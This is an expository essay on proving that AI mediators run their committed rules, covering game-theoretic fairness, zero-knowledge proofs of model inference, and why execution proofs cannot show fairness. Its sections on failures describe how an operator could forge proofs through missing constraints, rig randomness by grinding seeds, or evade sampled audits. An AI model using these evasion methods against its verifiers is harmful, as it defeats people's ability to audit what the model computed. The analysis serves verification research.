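# Proof of correct execution and proof of fairness for AI mediators

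## Mediators, recommendation rules and cryptographic proofs

A mediator is a party or program that collects reports from several participants and sends each a recommendation or an outcome. Its rule is the function that maps reports to recommendations, and this function may be randomized. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) gives the example of a ridesharing company that has more information than any one driver and recommends what each should do, though drivers can ignore its recommendations. Another example in the paper is a marketplace that helps a buyer and a seller agree on a price without knowing what the item is worth to either.

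When the mediator is a program, especially a neural network, its operator may not want to publish it. With cryptography, the operator can fix the program in advance, keep it secret, and later prove that it produces a particular output on a particular input. This is called an execution proof. A biased rule can run exactly as written, so an execution proof is not evidence that the rule is fair, though people often take it as such.

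Mediators of this sort are already used commercially. RealPage's software, which Dai and Merotto (2026) use as a motivating case in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, combined nonpublic data from competing landlords and recommended apartment rents to them. Tenants were not participants, and a rule that suits every participant can still be bad for everyone else. Some mediators act for the players instead of advising them. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that puts language-model agents into social dilemmas, the agents propose mediators and pick one by approval voting. The winning mediator counts how many players have delegated their move to it and plays the same action for all of them. A player who has delegated has no recommendation to disobey, so obedience is an issue only for mediators that recommend actions.

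Participants have to trust both the rule and the mediator's conduct. The economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), makes the second part explicit by imagining a trustworthy central mediator with whom each individual communicates separately and in confidence. If the mediator is not trustworthy, even a good rule can fail. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells how Goethe tried to find out what his publisher would pay for the right to publish one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. Goethe's rule was sound, but the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

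### Recommendations worth following

The game of Chicken shows what a mediator can add. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head towards each other, and each chooses to dare or yield. Each cell of the table gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's, and a letter that stands for the probability that the mediator recommends that pair of actions.

| | Bob dares | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | 0, 0 (never recommended) | 7, 2 (probability x) |
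| **Alice yields** | 2, 7 (probability y) | 6, 6 (probability z) |

Without a mediator, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player does best given what the other does. This game has three. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, which leaves the yielding driver with 2. In the third, Alice and Bob each independently yield with probability 2/3, which gives both an average of 4⅔ but sometimes ends in a crash.

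Suppose a mediator announces a rule under which it picks one of the three non-crash cells, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only his or her own part. Then x = y = z = 1/3. Should the drivers follow its recommendations?

The relevant concept is correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a distribution over joint recommendations from which no participant gains by disobeying. Write p for the probability of a joint recommendation, u for a given player's payoff, a for the action recommended to that player, and s for the recommendations to everybody else. Then for every player, every a and every alternative action b,

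∑ p(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ ∑ p(a, s) · u(b, s),

where both sums run over all possible s. This is the obedience constraint. Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing a turns them into expected payoffs, given what the recommendation reveals. On the left is what the player expects from obeying, on the right what the player expects from switching to b while the others obey.

In Chicken this comes to four inequalities, two of which take care of themselves. If Alice hears "Dare", she knows that Bob heard "Yield", so obeying gets her 7 and switching gets her 6. The same goes for Bob. If Alice hears "Yield", Bob may have heard either thing. Obeying is worth 2y + 6z to her, before dividing, and daring is worth 0y + 7z. She obeys if

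2y + 6z ≥ 7z, that is, 2y ≥ z.

For Bob the same calculation, with x in place of y, gives 2x ≥ z. These are the only conditions that can fail. Daring instead of yielding gains a driver 1 if the other yields and loses him 2 if the other dares. So a driver who hears "Yield" will comply as long as, in that situation, the other driver dares at least half as often as he yields.

The announced rule passes, since 2/3 ≥ 1/3. A driver who hears "Yield" thinks the other is equally likely to dare or yield, and so expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from daring. Each driver's average payoff is (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses the same game and distribution, and points out that no lottery over the Nash equilibria could give both drivers 5. The two payoffs add up to at most 9⅓ in any of the three equilibria, and here they add up to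 10.

The mediator can't always recommend that both yield, which would give each driver 6, because then z = 1 and x = y = 0, and both conditions fail. Each driver would know that the other is about to yield, and would dare. Adding the two conditions gives x + y ≥ z, so z can't exceed 1/2. The drivers' payoffs sum to 9 + 3z, so the best equal split is 5.25 each, with z = 1/2 and x = y = 1/4. The announced rule gives slightly less, but it makes obeying strictly better than disobeying, whichever recommendation a driver hears.

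All of this depends on the mediator keeping each player's recommendation secret from the other. If it reveals to Alice that both of them were told "Yield", she gets 7 from daring and 6 from obeying, so she has a reason to disobey even though the rule hasn't changed.

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews the laboratory evidence on whether real people behave this way, including an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich with a version of Chicken. Subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not, so people do respond to whether the advice is worth taking. Forges and Ray warn that it is hard to say why subjects ignored the remaining quarter of the good advice. The subjects may have struggled with the conditional probabilities, or doubted that the other player was rational.

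### Honest reports

Alice and Bob have nothing to report, because everybody knows the payoffs. But most mediators need information that only the participants have, such as a seller's costs or a driver's destination, and the participants can lie about it.

A communication equilibrium covers this case. Participants report to the mediator, it sends private recommendations that may depend on all the reports, and everyone finds it best to report honestly and then obey. Zhang and Sandholm single out what separates this from correlated equilibrium: the mediator can pass information from one player to another, and players can send it false or empty messages. The requirement is stronger than honesty plus obedience checked one at a time. As Dai and Merotto spell out, it also has to rule out the double deviation, in which a participant misreports and then disobeys the recommendation that the lie produced.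 Formally, let U(t; r, d) be the expected payoff of a participant whose true information is t, who reports r and who reacts to recommendations according to some plan d. Then

U(t; t, obey) ≥ U(t; r, d)

must hold for every t, every possible report r and every plan d. If the participants have no private information, r drops out and only obedience is left. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, shows that the condition is then exactly Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

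Myerson's Nobel lecture gives an example of a rule that seems fair but rewards lying. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and all four combinations are equally likely. The mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between. If a seller whose true value is $0 reports it honestly, he sells at $10 or $50 with equal chances, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he sells only half the time, but at $90, for an average profit of $45. He does better by lying, and by the same arithmetic, so does a buyer who values the object at $100.

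Myerson repairs the plan by changing what happens when exactly one of the two is eager to trade (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100). The mediator now recommends a trade with probability only 5/6, and the eager party's profit from a trade rises from $10 to $20. An eager trader can then expect $33.33 from either honesty or lying, so honesty is an equilibrium, but one time in twelve a trade that would have helped both sides doesn't happen. The mediator must also keep reports secret. If an eager seller learned before reporting that the buyer had reported $100, he could expect $66.67 from lying and $50 from telling the truth.

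Sometimes a recommendation rule cannot be repaired to remove the incentive to lie or disobey. Dai and Merotto study firms that compete on price, where each firm knows only its own costs. In their model, the only communication equilibrium gives the same outcome as having no mediator, because any rule that used the cost reports to change prices would give some firm a reason to lie or disobey.

Incentive compatibility means that no participant gains by misreporting private information. Myerson's broader use of the term also includes obedience. Neutrality means that swapping the participants' identities swaps their treatment and changes nothing else. Social choice theorists call this anonymity, and it is one of several definitions of fairness. In Chicken, a rule is neutral when x = y. A neutral rule may not be incentive compatible. For example, the split-the-difference plan treats buyer and seller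 symmetrically but rewards both for lying.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

So far the participants could read the rule. If the operator wants to hide it, the participants need some assurance that a fixed rule exists at all. They can get it from a commitment, a short published value that fixes hidden data so that the owner can't change the data later without anyone noticing.

Suppose a seller writes her price on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope and puts the envelope on the table. The buyer can't see the price, which is the hiding property, and the seller can't change it, which is the binding property. The buyer then makes an offer. If the offer is at least her price, she opens the envelope and they trade. If it is lower, she would like to convince him of that without revealing the price, but she can't do this with a paper envelope.

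Canetti and colleagues show how a seller can commit to a price without revealing it. Their scheme uses two numbers, g and h, picked at random from a large set in which it is easy to raise a number to a power but infeasible to recover the exponent. The seller writes her price in binary. For each digit, she draws a secret random exponent ρ and publishes g^ρ if the digit is 0 or h^ρ if it is 1. She opens the commitment by revealing the exponents.

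A small example modulo 7, where only remainders after division by 7 matter, shows why this works. Let g = 2 and h = 4, and suppose the seller publishes the value 2. This could be 2¹, which seals a 0, or 4² = 16, which leaves remainder 2 and seals a 1. The buyer can't tell which, so the digit is hidden. With numbers this small the seller can cheat, because she knows both exponents and can open the value either way. With enormous numbers, finding both would require her to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which no one knows how to do in feasible time on an ordinary computer.

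The seller still needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a precise statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7, the hidden price is 6 and the buyer offers 4. The seller has to prove the statement "the committed price is above 4". She builds the proof from a witness, the secret information that makes the statement true, which here consists of the price and the exponents. In binary, the prices above 4 are 101, 110 and 111, which are exactly those with a 1 as the first digit and at least one more 1 after it. The seller therefore proves that she knows the h-exponent behind the first published value and the h-exponent behind at least one of the other two. A standard procedure lets her do this without showing which one. The buyer learns that the price is 5, 6 or 7, which he would have learned anyway from an honest refusal.

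Such a proof must be complete, meaning that a seller with a true statement and a valid witness can always convince the buyer. It must also be sound, meaning that a seller who tries to prove a false statement will be caught except with negligible probability. These guarantees assume that certain computational problems are hard and that the cheater's computing power is limited. A quantum computer large enough to calculate discrete logarithms would make a different method necessary. Canetti and colleagues compare this with the lock icon in a web browser, which people rely on every day despite much the same caveats.

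The choice of statement to prove is critical because the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Canetti and colleagues use separate proofs for hidden rules. One accompanies the commitment and shows that the hidden rule has a stated property, such as incentive compatibility. Another accompanies the outcome and shows that the committed rule produces it from the reports received. An earlier version of their paper applied the method to correlated equilibrium, where a principal keeps the distribution secret and proves to the players only that following the recommendations is in their interest and that the random draw followed that distribution.

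Alice and Bob face a mediator that has announced x = y = z = 1/3 and published a commitment to its program. They want to know whether the hidden program matches the announcement, whether following its recommendations is in each driver's interest, and whether it favours one of them. They also want to know whether anyone rigged today's draw or revealed one driver's recommendation to the other. The operator then gives them a valid proof that today's recommendations came from the committed program. Which of their concerns does a proof about one run address?

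## What a proof of correct execution establishes

The operator's proof settles few of the items on Alice and Bob's list. It shows that the committed program produced today's recommendations and that nobody edited them afterwards. It doesn't show that the program matches the announcement, that either driver benefits from obeying, or that the program treats them equally, and it can't show that nobody leaked a recommendation. Whether it rules out a rigged draw depends on exactly what the operator proves.

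For a neural network, the basic statement consists of two equations. Let θ be the network's weights (the numbers that training sets), f_θ the network with those weights, x the input and y the output. Let r be the randomness that hides the weights inside the commitment, like the seller's secret exponents. The operator proves that it knows some θ and r such that

com = Commit(θ; r) and y = f_θ(x).

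The commitment com, the input and the output are public, and the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) usually is too. The weights, r and all the values inside the network stay hidden. The two equations don't restrict θ, so any weights yield a valid proof if they are run honestly.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee computational integrity. The guarantee addresses the concern that an output isn't what the program gives on that input. The paper treats the concern that the program may not do what people wanted as a separate one. Its example is a car that should stop at stop signs. If the car's program misses some of the signs, the decision to drive on will still come with a valid proof of correct execution.

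The basic statement needs two changes for a mediator. First, the input contains everybody's reports and the output everybody's recommendations, which have to stay private, so the operator can publish commitments to them instead and open to each participant only his or her own part. Second, if the rule is randomized, the program also needs a random seed s, so the second equation becomes y = f_θ(x, s). An operator who is free to choose the seed can rig the draw. Under the announced rule for Chicken, a third of all seeds produce the recommendation that Alice dare and Bob yield, so an operator who favours Alice needs about three tries to find one, and can then give a valid proof of that run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models that avoids this problem by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies and making the seed part of the statement.

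### From weights to constraints

To get from a trained network to a proof, the operator goes through seven steps.

1. It fixes the architecture.
2. It converts real numbers to integers. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, give the usual rule: a real number a becomes a · 2^k, rounded down, where k sets the precision. This is a form of quantization.
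3. It rewrites every layer as constraints. Most are equations between integers modulo a large prime p, and the rest require that certain values appear in a fixed lookup table. Together they form an arithmetic circuit.
4. It commits to the weights and publishes com. It has to do this only once per model.
5. It runs the integer network on the input and records every intermediate value. This record, together with the weights, is the witness.
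6. It computes a proof that the witness satisfies every constraint and that the weights in it are the committed ones.
7. The verifier checks the proof against com, x and y.

A single neuron can illustrate the constraints. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. In this example the function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With weights of 0.75 and −0.5, a bias of 0.25, and inputs of 1.5 and 0.5, the output in ordinary arithmetic is 1.125 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.125.

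With k = 2, the operator multiplies the weights and inputs by 4, which gives weights 3 and −2 and inputs 6 and 2. The products are then 16 times too large, so the bias has to become 0.25 · 16 = 4. The first constraint is

v = 3 · 6 + (−2) · 2 + 4 = 18.

To return to the original scale, the operator has to divide by 4. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no division with rounding, so the operator supplies a quotient q and a remainder t, and the circuit checks that

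v = 4q + t, where t is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

Here q = 4 and t = 2. The last constraint requires the pair (4, 4) to appear in a table that lists every permitted input to ReLU with its output. The neuron's output is therefore 4, which represents 4/4 = 1. The true answer is 1.125, and the difference is rounding error from the coarse scale.

The arithmetic is done modulo p, so it is important to bound every number. Let p = 97, and let the table cover inputs from −12 to 11. Then 4q + t can take 96 different values, fewer than 97, so only one choice of q and t fits any given v. If the circuit's author forgets to bound q, then q = 53 and t = 0 also pass for v = 18, because 4 · 53 = 212, which leaves remainder 18 after division by 97. The operator could then claim an output of 53/4 = 13.25 and produce a valid proof of it.

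Language model computations can produce numbers close to these bounds. Solberg uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a single sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹. Solberg therefore proves, for every constraint, that neither side can grow large enough to wrap around.

### Checking a sum without seeing the weights

The prover must also convince the verifier that 3 · 6 + (−2) · 2 equals 14 without revealing the 3 and the −2. Most provers for large models do this with the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). The neuron's sum has two terms, so it needs one round.

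Draw a straight line through the two weights, with w(0) = 3 and w(1) = −2, so that w(z) = 3 − 5z. Do the same for the inputs, which gives x(z) = 6 − 4z. The operator claims that the sum is 14 and sends the product of the two lines,

g(z) = 18 − 42z + 20z².

The verifier first checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 − 4 = 14. It then picks a random number, say 10, and asks the operator for w(10). The operator answers −47 and proves that this value lies on the committed line. The verifier computes x(10) = −34 itself and multiplies the two values to get 1,598. This equals g(10), so the verifier accepts.

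If the operator had claimed a sum of 20, it would have had to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so with 97 possible challenges, the verifier would miss the lie at most 2 times in 97. Real systems draw challenges from much larger sets. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable.

The answer −47 reveals something about the weights. A second answer at another point would reveal the whole line, and therefore both weights. To prevent such leaks, zero-knowledge provers mask the committed values with fresh random numbers, as in *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026). Sable doesn't mask them. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

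In a full network, the constraints must also tie the layers together. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. It requires every matrix multiplication to take the previous layer's output as its input, be computed correctly, and use the committed weights. Without the link between layers, an operator could feed invented numbers into the last layer and get any answer it liked, even while multiplying correctly by the committed weights.

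### What the verifier gains

A participant who checks a valid proof against com knows that the operator did not switch to another model and that nobody altered the output in transit. If Alice and Bob also compare their copies of com and they match, they know that the same weights served both. Without this comparison, an operator could show them different commitments, use a different network for each, and still produce a valid proof for every run.

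People can rarely detect such substitutions from outputs alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduces the prover FlashProve, mentions a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with a model's text as it leaves the server. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions fairwashing, in which a provider shows the auditor an unbiased model but runs a biased one for its users. Fairwashing is the most relevant of these for a mediator. It fails if the auditor and the users check their proofs against the same commitment.

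An execution proof can make other evidence about fairness more useful. If an auditor tests a set of weights and finds no bias, that result helps a party to the mediation only if they can tell that the mediator is using those weights. An execution proof can show this, but it doesn't replace the audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a workshop on AI verification singled out this use of execution proofs and considered it both feasible with current methods and commercially attractive.

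### Where the binding can fail

Even the narrow claim, that y came from the model behind com, can turn out weaker than it sounds.

One reason is that the committed model may differ from the one people know. Production systems use floating-point numbers, so the result of a sum can change with the order of the additions, which depends on the hardware and how many requests it handles at once. A proof needs an exact function, so the operator commits to an integer version. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, with the 16-bit original on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The two versions gave the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured about 85% for their own conversion. An earlier attempt of theirs kept only 12 bits in the network's main data path and produced nonsense,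 yet a proof that this model had run correctly would still have been valid.

These disagreements do little harm to average quality. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg's integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a changed recommendation still matters to the participant who receives it. An operator can avoid the problem by running the integer version for everyone, as Solberg's design requires. Any test of the rule's fairness should then use the integer version too.

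The proof also doesn't cover what happens before x or after y. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money outside the model, such as cutting off part of the conversation or using a cheaper hidden prompt. Its design therefore commits to the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the stopping rule as well as the weights. FlashProve covers less. According to Solberg, it doesn't check sampling, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes verification as a shorter reply.

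A mediator's network might output a score for each action, while a few lines of ordinary code turn the scores into recommendations. If the circuit leaves out those lines, the operator can prove that the scores were computed correctly and then recommend whatever it wants. The operator can also run the whole computation correctly on the wrong reports. Allen and colleagues use the term "data integrity" for the assurance that a program got its data from the stated source, and a proof of correct execution alone doesn't provide it.

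The circuit can also contain mistakes, like the forgotten bound on q. Xue and colleagues note that attackers have used missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions. Such mistakes are hard to notice because an honest operator's proofs all pass. Tests with honest runs can't settle either of the two questions Lim and Yong distinguish, which are whether the constraints capture the intended model and whether a cheater can prove a false statement about the constraints.

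Researchers look for these mistakes in several ways. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a tool that simulates cheating by planting values from a deviating run into a witness and checking whether the constraints still accept it. Most of the forgeries that passed exposed missing constraints rather than wrong ones. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) presents another tool, which searches for mismatches between a zkVM's rules and its constraints. A zkVM is a virtual machine that can prove the execution of ordinary compiled programs, so nobody has to design a circuit for each one. The tool found 11 previously unknown bugs in five zkVMs.

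Xue and colleagues instead reason about the circuit as a whole to delete checks that the other constraints already imply. Removing checks speeds up the prover, but it is easy to delete too many. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and bounds both x and y between 0 and 10. Either bound follows from the equation and the other bound, so either can be deleted. Deleting both would let x take any value. Their tool records which constraints support each conclusion and prevents such circular deletions. It removed a quarter of the constraints on average, and nearly half in the best case, without allowing any new forgeries.

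A zkVM proof covers the compiled program, but people read the source code, and a compiler bug can make the two behave differently. A participant who has read a mediator's source code and checked a valid proof is therefore also trusting the compiler. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) reports on 88 known bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler, which zkVMs reuse. Of these, 48 reproduced on the zkVM SP1 and 46 on Jolt. Because these are known bugs, the result doesn't mean that half of all programs compile wrongly.

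Finally, the proof system itself may be flawed. Some systems rely on public parameters, and whoever generated these may hold a secret that lets them forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated theirs locally, which is enough to measure speed but not to convince someone who doesn't trust them. FlashProve's developers proved in the proof assistant Lean that a false statement passes with only negligible probability. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

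### What proofs cost in 2026

Proving a computation takes far longer than doing it. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a prover for the small language model GPT-2, on a machine with 192 processor cores. It took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine generated in 94.55 milliseconds, about 1,560 times as long. Peak memory use rose from 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 532.4 gigabytes for 256. Their own system splits the network into parts, proves them in parallel and links them through shared commitments, which made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

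By November 2026, the best provers had brought the overhead below a factor of 100, on much larger models.

| Prover | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Slowdown compared with running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 192-core machine | 0.4 | about 1,560 times | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | one GPU | 44 | 41 to 50 times | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | one GPU | about 110 | 72 to 94 times | yes |

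The slowdowns are not strictly comparable. Solberg measures Sable's slowdown against a server that runs the same integer model, while Pogorelec gives FlashProve's slowdown per GPU, relative to a fast commercial-style setup on eight GPUs. FlashProve also benefits from its model's design, which activates only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters for any one token.

Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about as long to check. FlashProve's operator also spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

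Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while provers work with numbers of 31 to about 256 bits, as Xia and colleagues point out. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Solberg counts about 600 billion values to commit to when Qwen2.5-32B processes one sequence of 16,384 tokens.

For short inputs, most of the proving time comes from the model's weights. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took about 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model tested and 526 seconds for the largest, but going from 4 tokens to 32 made proving only about 1.8 times slower. The proving time for a mediator that reads a few numbers from each participant will therefore probably depend mainly on the size of its network. Proving many cases together can also save time. Lim and Yong packed twelve requests into one proof, which took 6.5 times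 less time than twelve separate proofs.

### Proofs that check only part of the run

An operator can cut the cost much further by proving only a random part of each computation. Lim and Yong divide the network into chunks. The operator commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and only then learns which chunks it has to prove. If M chunks are eligible, b of them are false and the verifier picks s at random, the chance of missing every false one is

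C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. In their largest run, on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2, the network had 163 chunks. The operator always proved the first and the last, plus three random ones out of the other 161. A single false chunk would therefore come to light with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%. It would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of catching it.

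The random sample has to come from a source outside the operator's control, after the operator has committed. If a formula derives the sample from the operator's own commitment, a dishonest operator can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the false chunk. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

Anchuri and colleagues check even less. The operator commits to the activation (the output value) of every neuron, in a form that lets it reveal any one of them later. The verifier picks a random output neuron j and asks for its activation a_j, the activations a_i of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights w_ij that connect them. It then checks that

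a_j = φ(∑ w_ij · a_i),

where φ is the nonlinear function. Next it moves to a random one of the neurons that feed into j and does the same there, and so on back to the input, which it already knows. Checking isolated random neurons would work less well, because two models given the same input tend to differ mainly in their late layers.

Producing such a proof takes milliseconds, while zkLLM, a full prover from 2024, needs around 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. In the experiments, the test never accepted a run from a model that behaved very differently from the right one, and several attempts to forge activations failed. The guarantee is weaker than a full prover's, because the formal argument covers only the case in which the operator substitutes a substantially different model. The method also reveals some of the weights and activations.

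Small changes are much harder to catch this way. Suppose an operator overwrites one neuron in a fully connected layer of 4,096 and computes everything after it honestly. Only one equation in the network is false, and a random path runs through it with probability 1/4,096. The verifier would need to check about 2,800 paths for a 50% chance of finding it.

Song's system also samples, but it checks the provider's actual floating-point computation, within a tolerance for rounding, so it needs no integer version. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half the tokens in every response wrong and still pass. Song can lower that limit to a tenth with 6.6 times as much proving work, but explicitly excludes small acts of tampering from the system's goals.

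Proving only part of a run is a sensible way to catch a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, because such a company cheats repeatedly and on most of the computation. But a dishonest mediator may cheat only once, to change a single recommendation, so participants need a proof of the whole run to rule that out.

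## Why a correctly executed rule can still be unfair

If the operator proves every run in full, the circuit has no mistakes, and the seed comes from a source that nobody can influence, Alice and Bob can be sure that every recommendation came from the program the operator committed to. They still don't know whether that program is fair.

### Three rules for the same game

Suppose three operators have each committed to a different rule for Chicken. As before, x is the probability that the mediator tells Alice to dare and Bob to yield, y is the probability of the reverse, and z is the probability that it tells both to yield. When told to yield, Alice gains nothing by disobeying if 2y − z ≥ 0, and Bob gains nothing by disobeying if 2x − z ≥ 0. The payoffs in the table assume that both drivers obey.

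| Rule (x, y, z) | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff | 2y − z (Alice) | 2x − z (Bob) | Equilibrium? | Neutral? | Valid execution proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced rule (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5 | (2 + 7 + 6)/3 = 5 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tilted rule (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 4.2 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 5.8 | 1.2 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 3.8 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 | yes | no | yes |
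| Tempting rule (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.7 + 0.2 + 4.8 = 5.7 | 0.2 + 0.7 + 4.8 = 5.7 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | no | yes | yes |

The tilted rule gives Alice 2 points more than Bob, but Bob still does best by obeying it. When he hears "Yield", Alice has heard "Dare" three times out of four, so he averages 3 points by obeying and 1.75 by daring. His obedience doesn't show that the rule is fair to him. Without any mediator, he would average 4⅔ if both drivers randomized independently, as in the third Nash equilibrium.

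The tempting rule looks best because it would give each driver an average of 5.7 if both obeyed. But a driver who hears "Yield" knows there is an 8/9 chance that the other driver heard it too. If the other driver obeys, yielding is then worth about 5.56 and daring about 6.22. Each driver hears "Yield" in 90% of draws, so the gain from daring is 0.6 averaged over all draws. If only Alice dares whenever she hears "Yield", she averages 6.3 and Bob 1.8. If both do, they crash every time and get nothing.

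The rule (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) fails both tests because it gives Alice an expected payoff of 5.9 and Bob 4.9, and Alice gains by daring when told to yield. An operator can run any of these four rules correctly, or commit to one and then overwrite its output. All eight combinations of correct execution, equilibrium and neutrality are therefore possible, so the three properties are logically independent.

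### One run and many runs

To see why the proofs can't distinguish these rules, suppose the seed is a number from 1 to 30 and each program turns it into a recommendation as follows.

| Rule | Alice dares, Bob yields | Bob dares, Alice yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced rule | seeds 1–10 | seeds 11–20 | seeds 21–30 |
| Tilted rule | seeds 1–18 | seeds 19–24 | seeds 25–30 |
| Tempting rule | seeds 1–3 | seeds 4–6 | seeds 7–30 |

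Today's seed is 27, so all three programs tell both drivers to yield. Each operator gives a valid proof that its committed program returns this output on seed 27. The announced rule and the tilted rule differ on 12 of the 30 seeds, but not on 27. With only 30 seeds, Alice and Bob could collect a proof for every seed and reconstruct the rule. With a 128-bit seed, they would need more proofs than anyone could produce.

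An execution proof concerns one input and one output, while the properties that Alice and Bob care about depend on relationships among many runs. The obedience constraint sums over every draw in which a driver hears the same recommendation. Incentive compatibility compares what the rule does with a participant's true report and what it would have done with a false one. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2015) treats a mechanism as a program that computes a participant's payoff, and compares two hypothetical runs of it. The participant reports truthfully in one run and may report anything in the other. The mechanism is incentive compatible if the payoff from the truthful run is always at least as high, on average over any randomness.

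In Myerson's trading example, a seller who values an object at $0 and a buyer who values it at $100 report their values honestly and trade at $50. An execution proof would confirm that the program set this price. But the seller would have got $90 from the same buyer by claiming a value of $80, which gives him a reason to lie. The proof would not show this, because the program never ran on that report.

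Checking neutrality also requires comparing two runs. If Alice and Bob swapped reports, the rule would have to swap their outcomes. If the rule is randomized, it must swap the probabilities of their outcomes, which can't be established from one draw.

Computer scientists call properties of this kind hyperproperties, a term that *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced for security policies. A trace is the record of one execution. A trace property, such as "Never tell both drivers to dare", is a set of permitted traces, and a program satisfies it if all the program's possible traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a program satisfies it if the set of all the program's possible traces is one of those sets. Checking a hyperproperty requires more than one trace (*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, 2023). One of Clarkson and Schneider's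 examples is secure information flow. To find out whether a secret influences a program's output, one has to ask what the output would be if the secret were different.

This distinction matters even when a mediator proves every run. If its program ever told both drivers to dare, anyone allowed to see both recommendations could find the violation in that run. But an incentive to lie may never appear in any run. Every seller might report honestly for years, out of decency or ignorance, and the complete archive of valid proofs would contain no run on a false report to compare with the others.

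To prove neutrality for every pair of reports, the operator needs a statement about the weights themselves:

for all a and b, f_θ(b, a) = swap(f_θ(a, b)),

where swap exchanges the two participants' outcomes. This is a property proof. The statement y = f_θ(x) contains no "for all".

### Procedural regularity

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, drew much the same line for decisions by public authorities, such as who gets a visa or a tax audit. They use the term "procedural regularity" for the condition that an authority makes its decisions under announced rules and applies them consistently in each case. It has four parts:

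- The authority uses the same rule for every decision.
- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the decisions will affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls the random inputs.

The method is to commit to the rule, the inputs and the decision, and then prove in zero knowledge that applying the rule to the inputs gives the decision. This covers more than a single execution proof because it also requires a common commitment, an early date and an independent seed.

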